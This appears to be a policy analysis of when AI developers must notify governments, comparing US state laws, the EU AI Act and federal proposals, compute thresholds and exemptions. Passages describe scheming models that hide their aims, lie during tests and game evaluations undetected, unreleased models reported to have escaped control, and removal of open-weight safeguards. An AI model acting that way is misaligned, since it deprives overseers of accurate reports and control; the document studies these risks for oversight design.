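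The published documents have already led to one dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The group could make its allegation because the framework was public, but OpenAI had written the ambiguous requirement, and the model was already on sale.

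*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, is the fullest study of how to implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way to get evidence when officials know too little to write detailed rules but cannot safely wait. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The study calls the law a "critical first step" but concludes that California still has to build the capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

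A company that uses a model to build its successor may have no reason to release the model, so the transparency report might never fall due. The state's main source of information would then be the internal-use summaries, which cover only the risks the company has assessed.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reached a similar conclusion in its October 2026 comparison of the three laws. It called compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more in any federal law, including minimum safety standards that an agency can set and enforce. These positions are compatible if transparency is only a start. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

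A trust-then-verify approach needs staff to do the verifying. New York's AI office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and public money, will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. On 17 November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

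New York is already considering a stronger law. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* that a proposed second RAISE Act would let regulators examine how companies develop their models, require audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit companies' computing power. Regulators would need to know about large training runs to enforce such a limit, so it would probably also give them the early notice that California gave up when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

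## What developers should tell, and at which stage

A government could ask for notice before training, during training, before internal deployment or before release. Earlier notice gives officials more time to act but less evidence about the model. A developer about to start training knows how many chips it has booked, but not whether the model will be able to hack into a bank. By the week before release, it has extensive test results, but officials have almost no time to use them.

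### Before training

Before training, a developer can truthfully report only its plan. It knows roughly how much compute it will use and where, what data it has collected, how it will protect the weights and which tests it means to run. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe every upcoming training run to the government, including the model's architecture and training objectives. Their appendices suggest detailed questions on cybersecurity and biology. A developer would list its cloud providers and data centre locations and state whether it intends the model for offensive hacking. It would also list all the life sciences papers, experimental protocols and datasets in the training data, which might hint at what the model will be good at.

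Officials could use such a plan to find testers with the right expertise and security clearance. They could also check the company's security while there is still time to improve it. This is probably the best practical reason for such early notice, because a company cannot build strong security in the week it discovers that its model is dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

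The same paper describes how prior notice might develop into stricter requirements. As models became more dangerous, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the planned training run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. Independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Companies that refused to take part could not accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, so they would struggle to train a frontier model.

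Nobody can tell from a plan what a model will be able to do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, write that dangerous capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably during training, although they note that other researchers doubt whether this is a basic property of larger models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* accepts this uncertainty but treats it as a reason to examine the largest training runs more closely.

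That answer is good if the duty is only to notify, but weaker if the developer needs approval, because a regulator must then decide whether the run may start, and a safety case written before training rests largely on forecasts. The developer could promise to stop or to tighten security if certain tests came back positive, and a regulator could judge that promise in advance. Even so, the case for approval, unlike the case for notice, depends on predictions that developers cannot yet make reliably. Both cases depend on progress continuing to require very large training runs. The paper concedes that its proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed this.

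### During training

Developers test snapshots of a model during training, so they can start to replace forecasts with results. If a snapshot finds a serious software flaw, developers know the model is capable of it. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the snapshot may only lack later training in tool use, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out, which specialists call elicitation. Schuett and colleagues consider elicitation crucial to reliable testing, and in 2024 they described testing for dangerous capabilities as still more art than science.

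Pistillo and Stix propose that developers report early signs of danger as soon as their tests detect them. The proposal draws on the event trees that nuclear engineers use to work out how an accident could unfold. A dangerous capability depends on simpler skills, which Pistillo and Stix call precursory capabilities, much as a bank robber needs to understand locks and, before that, to have steady hands. They arrange these skills in graded zones that lead towards a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

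The worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the lowest zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further up, it can reason that people have power over it and that it might do better to hide its aims. Next, it can lie about its goals and abilities during tests, and then keep doing so under strong oversight. In the highest zone, it can game its evaluations undetected.

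If a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, a model without it cannot have the capability, and officials can turn their attention elsewhere. But a model may have several of the necessary skills and still be far from the red line. Nearly every current model can pursue a goal, for instance, which is one such skill. If the duty began in the lowest zone, officials would receive a notice about every new model and learn very little. It would need to begin further along, at a point somebody would have to choose.

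Company policies did not guarantee the government notice before deployment when Pistillo and Stix reviewed them in 2024. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its standard level, but did not clearly commit to a time. OpenAI made no such promise in its policy. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the system card, with the model's risk scores, in August.

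Early sharing could speed up a race between developers. If a company learns that a competitor's half-trained model is already good at hacking, it may cut its own testing short to catch up. For this reason, Toby Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers should wait until deployment to share detailed results. Pistillo and Stix answer that developers should tell only national AI safety institutes, which do not compete with them and could keep the information confidential. Under their proposal, the institutes would protect the information more strictly as a model approached a red line, and classify it if necessary.

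Confidentiality can keep an alarming notice from competitors, but it does not control what officials do with it. Relying on confidentiality was therefore more convincing in 2024 than it is now. By November 2026 the US testing body, CAISI, was reporting informally to a White House office, and a government that sees AI as a contest with China might respond to such a notice by urging other companies to hurry.

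Any duty based on test results gives developers a reason to test less. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect a company from liability for what it reports, but a company might still prefer not to know something that would delay its launch. The law would therefore have to fix when tests take place, for example at each tenfold increase in compute and again when pre-training ends.

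### Before internal deployment

By the time a developer's staff start using a model, the developer has a first full round of test results. It also knows who will use the model, which computer systems the model will be able to reach and who will monitor it. Officials could ask about those arrangements before the model gets access to anything important, and start their own tests.

A notice at release comes too late for some of the most serious risks, because companies now use unreleased models to do a large part of their work. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company added in September, according to Infobae. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent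 in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But a yearly report filed in February, when AI led almost none of the company's research, would have been badly out of date by August.

A model that writes code and runs experiments can weaken a company's security or introduce hidden faults into the next model. It can also speed up development of that model, which leaves officials less time to prepare.

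After the summer's incidents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that companies had not been fully open about unreleased models that escaped control. They asked for more scrutiny of models before both internal and external deployment. A framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported on 26 October, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

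Americans for Responsible Innovation had worked out a scheme of this kind in August. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) defines "deployment" to include internal use, so its safety standards and government examinations would apply before any customer saw a model. It covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test is based on spending, the scheme would include a well-funded new laboratory without customers, which California's revenue test leaves out.

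The scheme's timetable follows US securities law, under which listed companies report every quarter and also file promptly after major events. Each developer would file a quarterly report on how far it had automated its AI research. If it discovered a material change between reports, it would have four business days to file another. The reports would centre on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute used for work AI does by itself and the share of that work that a human reviews. Estimates of how many hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced would only supplement these figures.

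A developer would also have to show that human oversight was meaningful. The tests include whether people can step in before the AI's work enters the company's wider research, and whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess it. An engineer who approves 2,000 changes a day is technically reviewing them, but this oversight would probably fail the second test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that these reports would help settle whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or soon stalls, because companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* similarly recommends a transparency law covering how companies manage the risks of automated research. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues that the danger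 is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

A practical objection is that internal deployment has no clear first day. Researchers try out snapshots throughout training, then a few engineers use one for real work, and some weeks later the whole company does. A developer could describe almost all of this as testing. Reporting on the company's research as a whole avoids the problem, and there is also a good technical argument for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, because what a system can do depends on the model, the compute it runs on, and its scaffolding (the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through long tasks). A company could therefore make an old model much more capable without training a new one.

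A quarterly report about research in general may not alert officials to a particular new model. The August scheme leaves the timing of notice partly to developers, whose safety frameworks would have to state when they notify the authorities. A regulator could, for example, require at least a short notice before anyone outside the testing team uses the model, or before the model can change the company's code or start experiments without a person approving each step. Companies already control who and what can change their code, so they would have a record of when the model gained that access.

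### Before release

Just before release, the developer knows more about the model than at any earlier stage, including its final test results, the safeguards it will ship with and who will use it. It still does not know what millions of users will find. Officials can now test something close to the finished product and warn the organisations it might endanger.

Testers learn more if they also get a version without safeguards. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI promised in their May 2026 agreements to give CAISI models with limited or no safeguards. Testers can then see what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers bypassed some of Fable's.

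Much of what a developer knows at this point would be useful to other people, and some of it would be useful to thieves and competitors. Kolt and colleagues therefore divide the information by recipient:

| Information | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, architecture, compute, data and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes, if they also contribute | Yes |
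| Safeguards, security and risk management | Yes | Yes, if they also contribute | Yes |

Under this division, a report to other developers about a model that helped a hacker would describe what the hacker did but leave out how the company had trained the model. Different agencies might also receive different information, since a cybersecurity agency has little need for details about pathogens. The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues admit. For example, a new method for making a model behave safely is a safeguard, but it may also be a commercial secret that makes the product better.

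Most proposals for this stage are clearer about what developers should report than about when. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a company to have a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks before deployment, with an exemption for small firms. A March 2026 bill described by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must tell the commission and what they must tell the public, including how they trained a model and whether they collect users' data. The bill focuses more on fair treatment in areas such as lending and housing than on dangerous capabilities.

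The information may also be hard to use once it arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal legislation, argues that the plan calls for risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits but omits the earlier steps they all depend on. If two companies test for hacking ability in different ways, for example, an official with both reports cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

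Schuett and colleagues would make reporting rules quite specific from the start, because governments know fairly well what they want to ask and companies have commercial reasons to answer vaguely. They would keep rules about how to test a model general until the science matures. A regulator could therefore specify what a company must report, such as which version it tested, with what tools, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, but let the company choose the test. The results would not be strictly comparable, but officials could see why they differed.

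### One model, from January to July

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue starts training a model on 1 January 2027. The training compute passes 10²⁶ operations on 1 March. Staff start using the model on 1 May, and the company releases it in the United States and Europe on 1 July.

Training averages about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day over the 59 days from 1 January to 1 March. At a constant speed, it passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations after six days, on 6 January, and reaches about 2 × 10²⁶ by the end of April. The table assumes that the company files its state reports at the end of each calendar quarter. It also includes the quarterly rule that BIS proposed in 2024, as if it had taken effect, and a hypothetical Chinese company with the same schedule.

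| Regime | When a government first hears | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024 | 15 October 2026 if the company had already planned the run, otherwise 15 January | That a run above 10²⁶ operations is coming or under way. Answers about security and tests follow at least some weeks later |
| EU notice | By 14 January at the latest | That the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, with an estimate of its compute |
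| Executive Order 14409 | 1 June, if the company takes part and gives the full 30 days | What officials find by testing the model themselves |
| California and New York, internal-use summaries | 30 June | The company's view of catastrophic risks from internal use, perhaps without the model's name |
| California and New York, transparency reports | 1 July | The model's uses and restrictions, with summaries of the risk assessments |
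| EU model report, if the company signed the Code | 1 July, or up to 15 business days later | Detailed tests, safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| China's generative AI filing | Before 1 July, with no fixed lead time | The company's safety assessment and test questions, and officials can try the model |
| US export controls | No date | Nothing, unless BIS imposes a licence requirement |

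The EU date follows from the Commission's guidelines. A company that estimates its compute on 31 December, the last day before training, has until 14 January to notify the Commission, and one that does so on 1 December has until 15 December. Even a company that did not foresee the size of its run would cross the threshold on 6 January and have to notify the Commission by 20 January. The Commission might receive no notice until July under the narrower reading of the AI Act, in which the duties begin when a model reaches the market.

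The American date in June is much less firm. It is based on the assumption that trusted partners get the model on the day of general release, and the detailed procedure, still unpublished in September, might set other dates.

No government hears anything on 1 March, when the model passes 10²⁶ operations, or on 1 May, when it may start to change the company's own software. Several of the rules use the 10²⁶ threshold to define which companies and models they cover, but none requires a notice on the day a model reaches it. On this timeline, the EU learns of the model almost six months before release but knows little except its size. California gets an account of the risks the day before release, and only because a quarter happens to end then.

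The proposals would fill some of the gap. If a snapshot tested on 15 February showed an early sign of serious hacking ability, Pistillo and Stix would have the company tell a safety institute then. Under the August scheme from Americans for Responsible Innovation, if the company discovered on Monday 10 May that the model had materially increased the automation of its research, it would have to report this by Friday 14 May. A simple rule requiring notice before internal deployment would require the company to report by 1 May, 61 days before release, when it already had test results to include. If a government could have only one notice about each model, this one would probably be the most useful, though it would come too late to improve security during training.

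### Checking a notice

A false notice may be worse than none if it reassures officials. Even an honest developer can make mistakes, so officials need some evidence written by someone other than the developer.

Compute is the easiest claim to check. The model above averages about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If its chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, the cluster has a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁹, which is only half of what would have made it reportable under Biden's order. Over the 120 days to the end of April, it could perform at most

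5 × 10¹⁹ × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose the company claimed that it had used the whole cluster for the whole period and performed only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold. Its chips would then have run at 17 per cent of their top speed. That is possible, but it is low enough for such an expensive machine to justify questions, which the data centre's records could help to answer.

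*Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that auditors of the largest data centres should receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. It also describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is training a model cannot reply in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use but not what it is computing. Suppose a company declares a cluster idle but secretly trains on a tenth of its chips. If the auditor sends puzzles to 50 chips at random, the chance of missing every busy one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The method works less well on a cluster that is declared to be in use, because a chip serving customers looks the same as one training an undeclared model. Inspectors would also have to visit occasionally to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

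Compute records don't show whether a model is dangerous, but officials can run their own tests and compare the results with the developer's notice. If they find an ability that the developer denied, the notice was wrong, but finding none is weaker evidence that it was right, because a company's own staff usually know best how to get the most out of its models, as Schuett and colleagues point out. A model that can hide its abilities, as in the later zones of Pistillo and Stix's example, might mislead both the officials and the developer's staff. Good testing also needs steady funding, and the Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

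An audit can show whether a company ran the tests it reported and acted on the results. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), licensed private organisations would check whether a developer had complied with the bill and whether its safety framework was adequate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the bill also requires developers to disclose information about their models, so the auditors would have to check those disclosures too.

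Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that enough competent private auditors exist. It would start with government examiners, who would work much like the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. If a market for private auditing developed, an auditor chosen by the company would join them, and later the government would choose a second private auditor. Companies would pay their auditors through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could depend too heavily on one company for its income, and a marked difference between two auditors' findings would prompt a review. These precautions address the risk that a company that picks and pays its own auditor will look for a lenient one, but they would do little about a shortage of people who understand the models.

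All these checks work best when the developer has filed something to check. Usage records may expose a large undeclared run, but a company that gives its staff a new model without disclosing it leaves few traces outside its own systems, so employees may be the only people who can report it. DLA Piper notes that the House draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, and under the August scheme a tip from one could lead to a special examination. An engineer who knows that the company trained a model on a rented cluster in March can tell officials which records to request, and those records can confirm or refute the claim. Officials can't get this help if the only person who knows about a model is the one who made it.

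## Individuals, small firms and others who fall outside the rules

Most people who train or modify AI models do not have to tell any government about it. Legislators often intended this, because they wanted to spare small developers the paperwork. Other gaps exist because of how laws define a developer, or because training methods improved after legislators set their thresholds. A person may fall outside the rules for several reasons, so closing one gap does not always bring that person under them.

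### Who owes no notice

Developers most often fall outside the rules because they use too little training compute. The EU's notice duty starts at 10²⁵ operations and the US state laws at 10²⁶, which excludes nearly every university and hobbyist. California's definition of a frontier model may also exclude GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, though this figure is speculative.

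A developer can pass the compute threshold and still avoid most of the duties because its revenue is too low. The state laws reserve most of their duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a draft federal bill would exempt developers below $50 million altogether, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bills in New York and Michigan in 2025 used a spending test instead, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Both applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training, and Michigan's also required at least $5 million on a single model. New York dropped its spending test when it adopted California's definitions.

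Some rules name only companies, as Biden's clause on model reports did. The EU's AI Act covers individuals only if they supply a model "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. A hobbyist with no business purpose is probably outside the Act, much as a biologist without federal funding is outside most US research rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that models academic groups and non-profits trained purely for research are a poor guide to what the Act should cover. If volunteers build a model together and put it on the market, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider.

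People who modify open weights do so little training of their own that they fall below thresholds that count only that training. The EU has a special rule for modifiers, but it covers very few of them.

Developers who never release a model avoid China's filing and the US state transparency reports. Large companies must still send California and New York summaries of the risks from internal use. A start-up that trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and never released it would have to report only critical incidents.

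The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, even from abroad, and a foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution but a European company builds the model into its own product, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. A small firm could therefore inherit duties for a model it did not train and may know little about.

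### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

Better data and algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less training compute each year. If the amount they need falls by a factor r each year, then after t years, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ operations.

Nobody knows r precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

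capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family alone would give a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20.

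*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5 from a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. The table applies these figures to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly factor r | Where it comes from | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Epoch AI, low end | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
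| 3.5 | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 22 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 50 | Epoch AI, high end | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

California's law took effect in January 2026. Suppose a developer finished a model that month using just over 10²⁶ operations. At Epoch AI's best guess, a competitor could match it with about 10²⁵ operations by January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws begin, and none of the three laws would cover the competitor's model. If the computation needed only halves each year, the same tenfold fall takes more than three years. Legislators who choose a fixed threshold are therefore relying on a rate of decline that researchers cannot estimate to within a factor of ten.

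The estimates may also be wrong for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A university group may therefore gain less each year than a large laboratory, and the figures in the later columns of the table may fall too fast.

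A small developer is usually catching up, which is easier than leading. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability. By that measure, the compute needed fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months.

A threshold based on spending would become outdated even faster, because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

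Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This widely quoted figure does not belong in the formula because it measures the cost of using a model to answer questions, whereas r concerns the computing needed to train one. Cheaper use still matters for small actors, since someone who already has a model can make many more attempts at a task for the same money.

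### How soon others can download the same abilities

Most individuals will never train a large model from scratch, because they can download one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

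Public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Even ten months is a short time for a government to write a rule or a bank to replace old software. If the lag of six to seven months held for Anthropic's Mythos model, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would have been due in October or November 2026.

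In late October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks worked on six releases of the browser and cost roughly $1,000 each, which many individuals could afford. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

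Developers have trained many of these models with surprisingly little compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. That is below both the EU and US thresholds and about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Yet Kimi scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and GPT-5 scored 150, well within the margin of error. This suggests that the compute needed for similar capabilities fell faster than most estimates of r predict, but one pair of models is weak evidence, especially when the compute figure for one of them is speculative.

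Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps explain such results. Epoch AI recounts that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute. Because the smaller model benefits from the original's training, a threshold that counts only the smaller training run will understate what the model can do. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so their factor of 6 may be too low for a developer who can use this method.

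### The EU's one-third rule for modifiers

The AI Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The European Commission's guidelines say that a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original model counts as posing systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

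Suppose someone rents eight Nvidia H100 chips for a week to modify Kimi K2.5. At 40 per cent of its top speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the total is

8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

A third of Kimi's training compute is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times more. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may now meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

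The Commission chose a ratio because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated modifiers of small and large models unequally. However, if a company published a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, others could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁶ to modify it without meeting the criterion, which is more than three times California's threshold for a frontier model. Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original compute face a much lower limit, a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

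Crossing the one-third line also does not always lead to a notice. Kimi's estimated compute is below 10²⁵, so a company that used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to modify it would take on the Act's basic duties but would not have to notify anyone, unless the Commission had designated Kimi as a systemic risk.

The ratio is also a poor measure of some dangers, because removing a model's safeguards or training it on examples of successful attacks may take very little compute. The guidelines can still cover such cases, since the one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a small modification made someone a provider, even though that person had little reason to expect it.

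### Four developers and whom they must tell

The table below compares four American developers in 2027, each with a different model:

- a large laboratory with more than $500 million in revenue, which trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in the United States and Europe;
- a start-up with $40 million in revenue, which trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in the same places;
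- a university group that trains a research model with 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights;
- one person who modifies Kimi K2.5 on eight rented chips and publishes the result.

| Rule | Large laboratory | Start-up | University group | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024, had it taken effect | Must notify BIS every quarter | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Executive Order 14409 | May offer the government early access | May do so, if it can find out how | May do so, if it can find out how | May do so, if they can find out how |
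| EU AI Act | Must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Must do the same | No notice | No notice |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Must send the states risk summaries and incident reports, register in New York and Illinois, and publish a report on the model | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| China's generative AI filing | Must file with the internet regulator before offering a public chatbot in mainland China | Must do the same | Must do the same | Must do the same, perhaps through a simpler local registration |
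| US export controls | No notice, unless BIS imposes a licence requirement | No notice, unless BIS imposes a licence requirement | No notice, because the weights are public | No notice, because the weights are public |

The start-up has to notify the European Commission about its model but does not have to notify anyone in its own country. If it used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations instead, it would also have to publish a basic report and tell the states about critical incidents, although California could not fine it for failing to do so. It would still not have to register or describe the risks of internal use.

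The entries for the university group and the individual would be the same even if their models were the best in the world at breaking into computers. Of these rules, only the 2026 executive order has a trigger that fits such a model, and it is voluntary. The Commission could also designate either model if its developer had placed it on the EU market as a provider, but somebody would first have to bring the model to the Commission's attention.

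### The case for leaving small developers out

Supporters of exemptions first point to the burden on small developers. BIS's 2024 proposal implied eight weeks of work a year, which a firm with 200 employees would hardly notice but a lone researcher would. The European Commission similarly argues that its one-third rule lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive regulation.

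The burden of notifying depends mostly on what the notice must contain. Someone who knows the figures could write the EU's compute notice in an afternoon. The larger burden comes afterwards, when the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. A law could require small developers to give notice without imposing those other duties.

Exemptions also protect open research. Academics often need published weights to study how models work, and researchers who fear a penalty may not publish them. Because free and open-source models support research and innovation, the AI Act gives them lighter documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. This division seems sensible in principle. A notice alone would restrict research much less than a licence. Volunteers who had to send the encryption email, for example, kept publishing code.

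Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Officials cannot inspect every home computer, and a person planning to attack a hospital will not notify the government first. If only honest people comply, the government will receive notices only from them, and officials might arbitrarily punish a few who carelessly fail to file. Supporters of wider duties can argue that prosecutors could use a missing notice against someone who later caused harm, but the extra charge would add little because the attack would usually be a crime anyway.

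Many legislators accept the argument that the risk is concentrated in a few firms. If those firms reach each dangerous ability first, officials learn from their notices what everyone else will have some months later. Governments can use that time to fix software or protect laboratories that make DNA, without knowing the name of everyone who downloads a model.

This works only while the largest laboratories stay ahead and officials use the lead well. Officials would not have learned from a notice about Mythos when Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3 or how easily users could remove its safeguards. The concentration may also weaken over time. A server with eight H100s performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent of its top speed. If the computation needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year (r = 10), then after four years a developer would need 10²² operations to match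 a model that takes 10²⁶ today. That server could perform them in 36 days, so individuals could train the equivalent of today's frontier models by about 2030. If r is 3.5, the same server would take more than six years, and individuals would still need a substantial cluster.

For now, the case for exempting people who train small models is strong. It is much weaker for a well-funded start-up that spends more on computing than it earns, or for a company that publishes the weights of near-frontier models.

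### Triggers based on ability

A trigger based on what a model can do, like the one in Executive Order 14409, stays tied to the same level of ability as training becomes more efficient. But it requires someone to test the model, which is difficult for small developers. Large laboratories employ people to do this, while a university group may not know how to measure hacking ability and cannot run the order's classified test itself. The European Commission is looking for measures of ability that smaller developers could apply fairly easily, and may use benchmarks in future.

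A government could help by publishing a plain description of the abilities that worry it and offering to run the tests. It could also base part of the duty on what a model is built to do. Someone who trains a model specifically to find software flaws knows its purpose without testing it. This trigger would miss abilities that appear unexpectedly, but those are more likely in large general models, which other triggers already cover.

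### Thresholds that officials can adjust

Drift would matter less if officials regularly updated the thresholds. Phillips-Robins and Singer recall that critics of California's vetoed SB 1047 feared a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine development and miss smaller, more efficient models. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would have let the attorney general replace the compute threshold with one based on cost, test results or company size. The final law instead requires a state department to send recommended changes to the legislature.

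The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations itself and must do so when technology requires it. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

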